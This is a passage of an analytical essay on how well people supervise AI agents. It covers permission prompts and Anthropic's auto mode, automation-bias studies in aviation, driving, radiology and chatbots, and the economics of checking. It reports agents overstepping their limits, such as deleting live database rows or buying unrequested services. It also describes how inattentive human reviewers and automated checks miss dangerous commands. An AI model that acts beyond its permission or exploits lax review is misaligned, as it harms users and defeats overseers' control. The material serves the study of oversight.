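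Blanket permissions are better evidence of how users feel about the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules so broad that Anthropic considers them practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 percent of users had either worked in that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

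All of these people did something to stop the questions, but they may not have wanted to stop them for good. A developer may click "don't ask again" because they are in a hurry, and the permission can stay in place after the rush is over. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They found that scrutiny depends on time pressure as well as on trust and the importance of the task, and they advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

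Approving each action is often a poor option too, because the prompts can be numerous and hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and their users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the request, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

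Other companies' products have similar problems. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts show the bare command on a single line. ChatGPT Actions and the default version of the agent Manus give no context when they ask whether to allow an action. The coding agent Devin asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, so they get fewer questions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode with automatic review.

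### Planted commands

The simplest way to test whether reviewers pay attention is to plant requests they should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

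The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, the testers stopped only six, or about 5 percent. If equally inattentive people had reviewed everything the check allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

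Testers also got worse over a session. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

The test has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gains if users let it work longer without interruption. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing they approved would do much harm. Developers might read more carefully on their own machines, but they might also be more rushed. The announcement also gives no figure for harmless commands that auto mode blocked, which matters because a check that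 blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with typical review rather than careful review. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported on his weblog that Anthropic staff had told him the main risks were far lower than with "the average human reviewer". The average is a sensible standard for choosing a default, since most users will be near it. But the comparison doesn't show whether a bank or a hospital should let auto mode replace a trained reviewer who has time to read.

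Evidence from real work suggests the same, with even more caveats. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

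These shares cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. Users also chose their own mode in those months, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. At Anthropic's request, outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. In one series, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements, but those tests involved no human reviewers.

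### Tests by other researchers

Nobody independent of Anthropic appears to have repeated the planted-command test. In the closest outside experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who work outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action themselves stopped 59.6 percent of these.

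A second group used an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These participants stopped 53.9 percent of those seven, so answering fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably stricter. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and stopped only about 40 percent, mainly because they usually set the rule to "ask" and then approved the action when asked. All three groups reported feeling in control.

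Yan's result neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's. The automated reviewer never had to block anything by itself, and Yan notes that other research found that such reviewers miss some cases. Users might also have wanted many of the seven actions. Of those who had to approve each action, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which doesn't suggest that they weren't paying attention.

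People also review requests better when the approval prompt includes more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the file contains invoice details the user wanted to keep private. Participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, and 32.5 percent when they could also see the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps.

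When the interface arranged those same facts around the consequence of the action, participants approved 24.2 percent, although the gain over the plain log could be due to chance. The better prompts took about twice as long to answer, with a median of 33 seconds for the arranged version and 16 for the conventional one. Participants also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests. Some approvals that look careless may therefore result from a lack of information.

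Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each use an agent to write six short functions. Two of the finished functions contained a planted defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 percent of these defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their first-round results. When they missed a defect, they were highly confident in their solution 79 percent of the time.

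Anthropic had suggested that experienced users interrupt more because they have better instincts for when to step in. In this experiment, experience with agents made no difference to how many defects people fixed, but skill in the programming language did. A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

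| Study | Reviewers | What was wrong | Share stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 28%, then 51% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the prompt |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

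The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, though people did worst where bad requests were rarest and where they had other work to do. Everyday use of a coding agent resembles Anthropic's test in both respects. The exact 13.6 percent figure may not hold elsewhere, but it is probably a better guide to ordinary approval than the 60 percent people achieved when two in five actions were out of bounds.

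### Defaults as a form of delegation

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic switched users who had never set a default and notified them in the product. Users who had chosen another mode might see one offer to switch, and those who had pinned a mode saw no change. Large organisations and customers of cloud platforms still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

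Until August, users had to opt out of step-by-step approval, but since then they have had to opt in, so those who do nothing now delegate by default. Someone who never opens the settings was approving commands in July and had stopped by September, although her wishes hadn't changed. Under the test of a willing handover, she has some information from the notice and the published results, and she can switch back with a keystroke, but it is much less clear that she chose the new arrangement.

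The February figures are better evidence of willingness because the default then favoured manual approval. A session on full auto-approval meant that somebody had chosen to turn the prompts off, and over 40 percent of experienced users' sessions ran this way. After August, a similar figure for auto mode could come from enthusiasm or inertia. Anthropic had cautioned in February that its default pushed new users towards manual approval and might account for some of the shift it observed.

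However, the old default was no more freely chosen than the new one. People may also have kept the prompts out of inertia, and the planted commands suggest that the prompts often gave them little protection. Auto mode adds a check for users who had been skipping permission checks altogether, even if no human performs it. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because its engineers were bypassing the checks to avoid tiresome prompts.

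Users sometimes have little say in the decision. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Administrators can also turn auto mode off or set a different default for their whole organisation. In such cases the company may have given up control willingly, while its employees work under the rules it sets.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The test results it published came only from Claude Code, so the case for the new default rests on evidence from software work. In its February study, the company had noted that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

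Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow that advice in auto mode, users must notice such a change in time to review it, without being prompted at every step.

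## Why human reviewers miss machine errors

Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session, so tiredness only partly explains why people approve what they should stop. Psychologists have seen similar lapses, which they call automation bias and complacency, among pilots, doctors and drivers since the 1990s.

Automation bias leads to two sorts of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from a machine without checking it or despite contradictory information. They make an error of omission when they fail to respond to a problem because the machine didn't report it. If the invoice agent recommends a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, and the clerk approves it even though she can see the change, she commits an error of commission. If the agent is supposed to flag duplicate invoices but misses one, and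 the clerk pays the same bill twice, she commits an error of omission.

Complacency means checking a system less closely than its error rate and the stakes call for. It depends on how the clerk monitors the agent, whatever the result. A clerk who no longer opens the invoices is complacent even if all of them are genuine. A missed error doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because a clerk who inspects a sensible sample will still let some bad invoices through.

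### Missed warnings in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether a computer aid makes people miss things they would otherwise notice. Eighty students each completed eight trials of about eight minutes in a simple flight simulator. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a waypoint on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

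The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It didn't announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always accurate, so the students could have caught every failure by checking the right instrument.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 percent). Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

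On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so exaggerated faith in it can't explain these errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. The students who had the aid found the session as difficult as the other group did, and they followed the moving target no more accurately.

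Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design, but the total scores are less alarming. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.68. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and, judging by the totals, about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have raised their total scores as long as it failed on fewer than about a fifth of events.

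An aid can therefore improve people's work on average while making them much worse at catching its mistakes. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious those mistakes are. Missing a waypoint had no consequences for these students, but a pilot who misses one engine warning may crash. The students were also beginners with about ten minutes of practice, so we can infer little about airline crews from their exact error rates.

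### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People then watch the automated task less because it seems to run well by itself, and each hour without a visible failure encourages them to watch it even less.

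Skitka's students had to watch a moving target constantly, while the aid appeared to be monitoring the gauges. A programmer who gets a permission prompt while thinking about a bug is in much the same position. If divided attention explains the missed errors, a reviewer with nothing else to do should catch more of them, but few employers pay someone just to watch a machine that is usually right.

Attention can fail even when people are looking in the right place. In a test-track experiment at Volvo, which Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving system for half an hour. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, 21 of the 76 drivers let their car hit the object even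 though they were looking at it.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers expected the car to deal with the object and didn't understand that they had to act. Drivers on a closed track may also assume that nobody would let them get hurt, so the share could be lower on a public road. But the result shows that a company can't confirm that people are supervising a machine by checking where they look.

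### When following the machine is reasonable

People who accept a machine's error aren't necessarily biased. Suppose an agent and a clerk each decide whether 1,000 invoices are genuine. The agent is right 99 percent of the time and the clerk 90 percent. Their errors are independent, so the clerk is no more likely to misjudge an invoice the agent got wrong than one it got right.

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
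|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | 891 | 99 |
| **Agent wrong** | 9 | 1 |

They disagree 108 times, and the agent is right in 99 of those cases. More generally, if the agent is right with probability *s* and the clerk with probability *r*, the agent's share of correct answers when they disagree is

*s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + r(1 − s)]*

which comes to about 92 percent here. If the clerk always trusts herself, the company gets 100 invoices wrong. If she always defers, it gets 10 wrong. Deferring is clearly the better rule, yet it lets through nine errors that she had spotted.

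She can't override the agent in only those nine cases, because they look the same to her as the other 99. She believes the agent is wrong in all 108, so she needs information beyond her own verdict to tell them apart. When she and the agent disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 that the agent is right, so overriding it because of a warning sign reduces errors only if that sign is more than 11 times as common among the nine cases as among the 99.

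Suppose the sign is a recent change of bank details, which she finds in eight of the nine cases and in four of the 99. If she overrides the agent only when she sees it, she prevents eight errors and adds four, and the total falls from 10 to six. If the sign had been present in 20 of the 99, the total would have risen to 22. (These sums treat all errors as equally bad. If a fraudulent payment costs far more than a delayed one, a weaker sign is enough to justify holding the money.)

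To override the agent in exactly those nine cases, the clerk would need a sign that is present in all of them and in none of the 99. In practice, she would have to check the invoices independently, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. Other information is less helpful but easier to get. She might have a list of the kinds of invoice the agent tends to get wrong, or a confidence score that is lower when the agent is mistaken. Her own feeling of certainty could also help, provided she is right more often when she feels sure.

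She could also phone about all 108 disagreements. That would take 12 calls for each error caught and miss only the one case in which she and the agent are both wrong. But this works only if she makes up her own mind before she adopts the agent's answer. A clerk who agrees out of habit has no disagreements to investigate, so she loses the best clue to where the agent's errors are.

Her disagreement also becomes less informative as the agent gets better. If the agent were right 99.9 percent of the time, she and the agent would still disagree about 101 times, but she would be right in only one of those cases. The problem is worse if their errors aren't independent. If the same skilful forgery fools both of them, they agree on it, and she has no reason to call anyone.

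A fair test for automation bias is whether people had strong enough evidence to justify overriding the machine. Skitka's students did, because they knew their instruments were always accurate. So did the Volvo drivers, who could see the object in the road. The test is harder to apply to doctors reading medical images, because their own reading can also be wrong.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

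In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for describing findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society whose journal published the study.

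| Experience | Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions cut accuracy almost by half even in the very experienced group, whose members had worked for more than 15 years on average. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion of a category that was too high.

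The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't measure the harm of bad advice alone. For example, a reader who would have got 60 percent right without suggestions would have gained 20 points from right suggestions and lost 40 from wrong ones. The study's abstract gives no figures for readers working without suggestions.

The human review added little. Across the 40 test images, the inexperienced readers' rates work out to about 62 percent correct, but they would have reached 70 percent by copying every suggestion. The very experienced readers' rates work out to about 71 percent, one point better than copying.

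Some of the readers' deference was reasonable. They had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and couldn't know that nearly a third of the rest would be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, praises the study for using each reader as their own control, but cautions against applying its figures to practice because the system was simulated. Hospitals would be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong so often. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, but each could be harder to catch because readers would have more reason to trust the system.

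A study from July 2026 avoids some of these problems. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis. The readers found a median of 71 percent of those cancers when working alone and 39 percent when using the tool.

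These are errors of omission, and the readers' own earlier results show that many were avoidable. The readers apparently decided that images they had once found suspicious were normal because the tool had not flagged them. The sample was small, and every reader worked without the tool first, so the order may have affected the results. Two-thirds of the cases in this test had cancer, a much higher share than in real screening.

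The team also tracked the readers' eyes. In the cases with a missed cancer, readers with the tool fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4 percent shorter. These changes seem tiny compared with the fall in detection. Averaging over the whole image could hide a larger change around the tumour. But the readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, much as the Volvo drivers looked at the object in front of them.

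In the 14 healthy cases that the tool had marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the tool and only 21 percent without it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The tool gives each marked area a score out of 100 and shows any area that scores 10 or more, so readers may have found a low score reassuring despite the mark. In one healthy case, it marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without the tool to two with it.

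In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms misled inexperienced readers of brain scans most. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. It fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced readers.

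This is a clear null result for experts, but it rests on 30 ratings from three people. Dratsch's experts were much more vulnerable, possibly because they had to choose among several categories. When a false mark points to one spot on a brain scan, an expert can examine it and see that the vessel merely branches there.

The bias appears in other branches of medicine too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for ultrasound specialists, cites similar findings from chest X-rays and pathology. In the chest X-ray research, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. According to the review, nobody has yet given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, so its warnings to them are extrapolations.

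A reviewer can also rely on a machine without changing her answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists said they revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they gave a mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Pointing to an overlooked spot gives the doctor new evidence, but if the AI merely agrees with her, it may make her more confident in a mistake they share.

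### Experience with AI and security decisions

The radiologists' experience was with mammograms, and experience with AI may work differently. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They examined how readily respondents relied on advice from either a human or an AI system when identifying aircraft.

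Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, since beginners have learned what AI can do but not yet where it fails. This overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate how much they know.

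If that is right, a first course in AI could make some people worse reviewers. The rapid spread of chatbots may also be moving many people from slight aversion to AI to trusting it too much. But the study compared different people at one time rather than following them as they learned, and those who know a lot about AI may also differ from beginners in education or caution. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, without the pressure of a real military decision.

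Respondents' answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general, and whether the aid was described as highly competent. Some of this is sensible, since people should rely more on a well-tested system. But the description helps a reviewer only if it is true, and an individual operator can rarely check it.

Organisations can build the same reliance into their routines. Horowitz and Kahn describe two 2003 accidents involving the US Patriot air-defence system, in which three people died. Failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of using the automatic settings by default. An operator in that position has to both doubt the machine and depart from normal procedure, usually within seconds. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) study Army and Navy air defence, Tesla's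 Autopilot, and Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

### Cognitive surrender

In most of the older experiments, people monitored a machine, but chatbots also let people hand over their reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They contrast this with using a calculator, where a person delegates one well-defined step and still directs the reasoning.

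The two Wharton School researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 participants. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

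Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it in more than half of the trials. Compared with people working alone in the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Since nobody had to use it, the 15-point loss means that people got questions wrong that they could have answered correctly by themselves. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when they were wrong. This is a particular problem for oversight because doubt usually prompts people to check.

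This may have been reasonable trust rather than bias. On these figures, having the chatbot would improve a person's results as long as it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time, which a modern system should easily manage on short puzzles. Participants in the first experiment also had little reason to suspect that someone had tampered with it. But they could easily have checked its answers. For example, a ten-cent ball and a bat that costs a dollar more add up to $1.20, not the total given in the puzzle.

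The third experiment gives stronger evidence of bias because participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right, which gave them a motive to check the chatbot and a chance to notice its mistakes. Money and feedback improved their performance and may have weakened the effect, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. In the second experiment, which tested time pressure, correct answers from the chatbot protected people from the effects of haste, but wrong answers still misled them.

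People who trusted AI more, enjoyed hard thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability followed its wrong answers more often. These are correlations, and the experiments used brief puzzles with little at stake. A lawyer who has to sign a document might read it more carefully, but its errors would also be harder to spot than those in a short puzzle.

Shaw and Nave go further and propose that AI now forms a third system of human thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), the school's programme for managers, presents this system as equally influential as the other two. The results can be explained without a third system. Accuracy would rise and fall in the same way if participants copied the chatbot's answers, and the older idea of automation bias already describes people following a machine when the evidence contradicts it. The important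 new finding is that people do this with problems they could solve themselves, using a tool they were free to ignore.

Fluent language could make the bias worse, since an explanation can sound more confident than the answer warrants. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this a plausible concern that none of the clinical studies it identified had tested directly. Shaw and Nave's comparison doesn't settle the question, because their control group had no aid. A direct test would give one group a chatbot's full explanation and another group only its answer.

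### Conditions that weaken the bias

Skill at the task gives reviewers some protection against a machine's errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and skill in the programming language helped the programmers described earlier find hidden defects. That protection lasts only as long as people keep the skill, which is harder when a machine does the work.

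Military training might also help. In May 2025, researchers ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment in nine countries. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the armed forces. Cadets also differ from the public in age, education and how the academy selected them, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference in results.

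Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices working alone. One of the experiments in Skitka's report supports most of this, but suggests that training is slightly more effective than they concluded.

In that experiment, 144 students used the same flight simulator, either alone or in pairs. A second person made no difference to the number of errors, perhaps because each member of a pair left some of the watching to the other. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect, and neither did telling students they must check each one. Only explaining the two typical errors and how to avoid them helped. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with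 ordinary training.

Trained participants still followed 43 percent of the aid's wrong instructions. When the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it as often as everyone else. A wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question, but to catch an event the aid misses, she has to keep checking the gauges throughout the flight, even during long stretches when nothing is wrong.

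## What supervision costs and when it stops paying

Skilled and well-trained reviewers catch more errors, but a company still has to decide whether catching those errors is worth the reviewers' wages. If it isn't, the company has a reason to stop checking even when nobody is tired, careless or biased.

### The checking rule

Suppose a payment is wrong with probability *p*, and the clerk catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. A wrong payment that gets through causes a loss *L*, of which the company bears a share *s*. Each check costs *c*. If nobody checks a payment, the company can expect to lose *pLs* on it. If the clerk checks it, the company pays *c* and still loses *p(1 − d)Ls* on average, because she misses some errors. Checking is therefore cheaper when *c + p(1 − d)Ls* is less than *pLs*, which simplifies to

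*p × d × L × s > c*

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents. Say the invoice agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, the clerk catches 80 percent of the errors, each error costs $500, and the company bears the whole loss. A check takes her a minute and costs $0.50. It saves an expected 0.001 × 0.8 × $500 × 1, or $0.40, so the company loses an average of ten cents per check. Checking would pay only if the agent got more than one payment in 800 wrong.

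If the agent makes 100,000 payments a day, about 100 of them are wrong, and without any checks the company can expect to lose $50,000 a day. Checking every payment would take more than 200 full-time clerks and cost another $50,000 a day. The clerks would catch about 80 of the errors, which would cut the losses to $10,000 but bring the total cost to $60,000. The company therefore saves $10,000 a day by stopping the checks, although 100 wrong payments go out each day instead of 20.

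A more accurate agent can lead to more mistakes, even when the company has calculated correctly, because the company stops checking at the break-even point. With an error rate just above one in 800, the company checks everything, and about 25 wrong payments a day get past the clerks. If the agent improves very slightly, the company stops checking and about 125 get through. The agent would have to improve to one error in 4,000 to bring that number back down to 25.

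Careless checking is also hard to justify under this rule. If the clerks caught only 13.6 percent of errors, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers caught, a check would be worth about seven cents. A company could respond by improving the checks or dropping them, and dropping them is easier. False alarms further weaken the case for checking, because every good payment that a clerk holds up by mistake adds to the cost.

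### Large losses and other people's losses

If an error on a particular payment could cost $50,000, checking it is worth $40, or 80 times what the check costs. The check would pay for itself even at an error rate of one in 80,000. Invoices show their amounts, so clerks can check the large ones and let the small ones through.

Deciding whether to check is harder when nobody can tell in advance which error will be expensive. Suppose one error in 10,000 costs $5 million and the rest cost $500 each. The average loss per error is then about $1,000, a check is worth $0.80, and checking everything pays again. But at 100 errors a day, an expensive one occurs only about once every 100 days. The company would have a 40 percent chance of seeing none in the first three months and concluding, from thousands of real errors, that an error costs $500.

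The company may also bear only part of the loss. When the agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, the supplier may wait months for it or never get it. If the company bears half the loss, a check is worth only $0.20 to it, and the break-even error rate rises to one in 400.

With one error in 1,000, this doesn't change the decision, because checking wasn't worth its cost even when the company bore the whole loss. The conflict arises at error rates between one in 800 and one in 400. At one in 600, checking all the payments would cost $50,000 a day and prevent about $66,700 of losses, so the company and its suppliers together would gain from it. But the company's share of the saving is only about $33,300, so it stops checking. The company may have made an informed choice that it can reverse, but the suppliers never agreed to it, and how much of their loss the company ends up bearing depends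 largely on liability law.

### Checking a sample

A company that stops checking its agent's work altogether can no longer tell how often the agent is wrong. It stopped because the error rate was one in 1,000, but it knew that rate only because its clerks had been checking the work.

The company can keep measuring the rate of wrong payments cheaply by checking a random 1 percent of payments. Those 1,000 checks a day cost $500. The sample contains one wrong payment on an average day, and the clerks catch it four times out of five, which saves an average of $400 a day. On ordinary days, then, the sample costs the company $100 more than it saves.

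In return, the company gets an early warning. If the error rate rises tenfold, say because of a faulty software update, the daily sample contains about ten wrong payments and the clerks find about eight. If the company investigates whenever they find four or more, it has a 96 percent chance of noticing the change on the first day. At the normal error rate, this rule causes a false alarm about once in 110 days.

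At the new error rate, unchecked payments lose $500,000 a day. Checking every payment would cost $50,000 a day and prevent $400,000 of that loss, so each day of delay costs $350,000. If the company would otherwise have taken a month to notice, the warning from the sample is worth about $10.5 million, and the sample pays for itself even if such a failure happens only once in 280 years.

Sampling doesn't protect against a single disastrous payment. The clerks would have a 1 percent chance of drawing it and an 80 percent chance of recognising it, so they would stop it less than 1 percent of the time. To guard against one, the company has to check every large payment. A sample also reveals only the kinds of error that the clerks can recognise.

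Economists have long studied situations where finding out the truth costs money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered people who could gain by sharing risks but whose wealth only they know, unless somebody pays to verify it. According to the abstract, the cost of verification may help explain why insurance is limited and why debt often takes such a simple form. A fixed repayment is useful when checking is expensive, because the lender doesn't need to inspect the borrower's books as long as the money arrives.

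A company can supervise an agent in a similar way, by investigating only when something looks wrong. But while a lender will notice a missed repayment, a company may not notice that an agent has paid an invoice incorrectly. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid but may keep quiet if they are overpaid. The prospect of an inspection may also keep borrowers honest, because they know it could expose them. It does not stop software from making innocent mistakes, so the company benefits only from the errors an inspection finds.

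### What oversight costs in a bank

Few companies publish what they spend on supervising AI agents. *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide from the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that human oversight frequently accounts for 70 to 75 percent of the variable costs of running a customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, account for 20 to 25 percent. Experts in risk and bank operations tend to oversee the agent, which helps explain why oversight costs so much.

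These shares cover only variable costs. Oversight makes up a smaller share of total costs, which also include the fixed costs of computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey doesn't say how many banks it looked at or how it measured their costs. A high share also doesn't necessarily mean that a bank supervises a lot, because the share rises when tokens get cheaper, even if the amount of checking stays the same.

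Banks apparently plan to check only a sample of what agents do. When agents handle the paperwork for new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 percent of cases. Reviewing all of them at the same cost per case would make oversight five to ten times as expensive. In McKinsey's illustration, opening an account takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of human overseers, yet the cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, so some supervision is clearly affordable. But human review is the largest variable cost and therefore the one that managers will most want to cut, and McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need it.

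Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, draws on the same figures in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He argues that banks should put human checks where the value at risk, the effect on customers and the uncertainty are greatest, and where mistakes are hard to reverse. That largely follows from the checking rule. He also says the industry still needs evidence on which checks catch serious problems and which only add delay. In terms of the rule, banks know *c* from their payroll but have much less idea of *d*, so they can only guess at what they would lose by dropping a check, even though they can easily see the savings.

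### When the employee decides how closely to look

A company may want every invoice checked, but the clerk decides how carefully to check them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, with or without checking the result. The worker is perfectly rational and has no automation bias.

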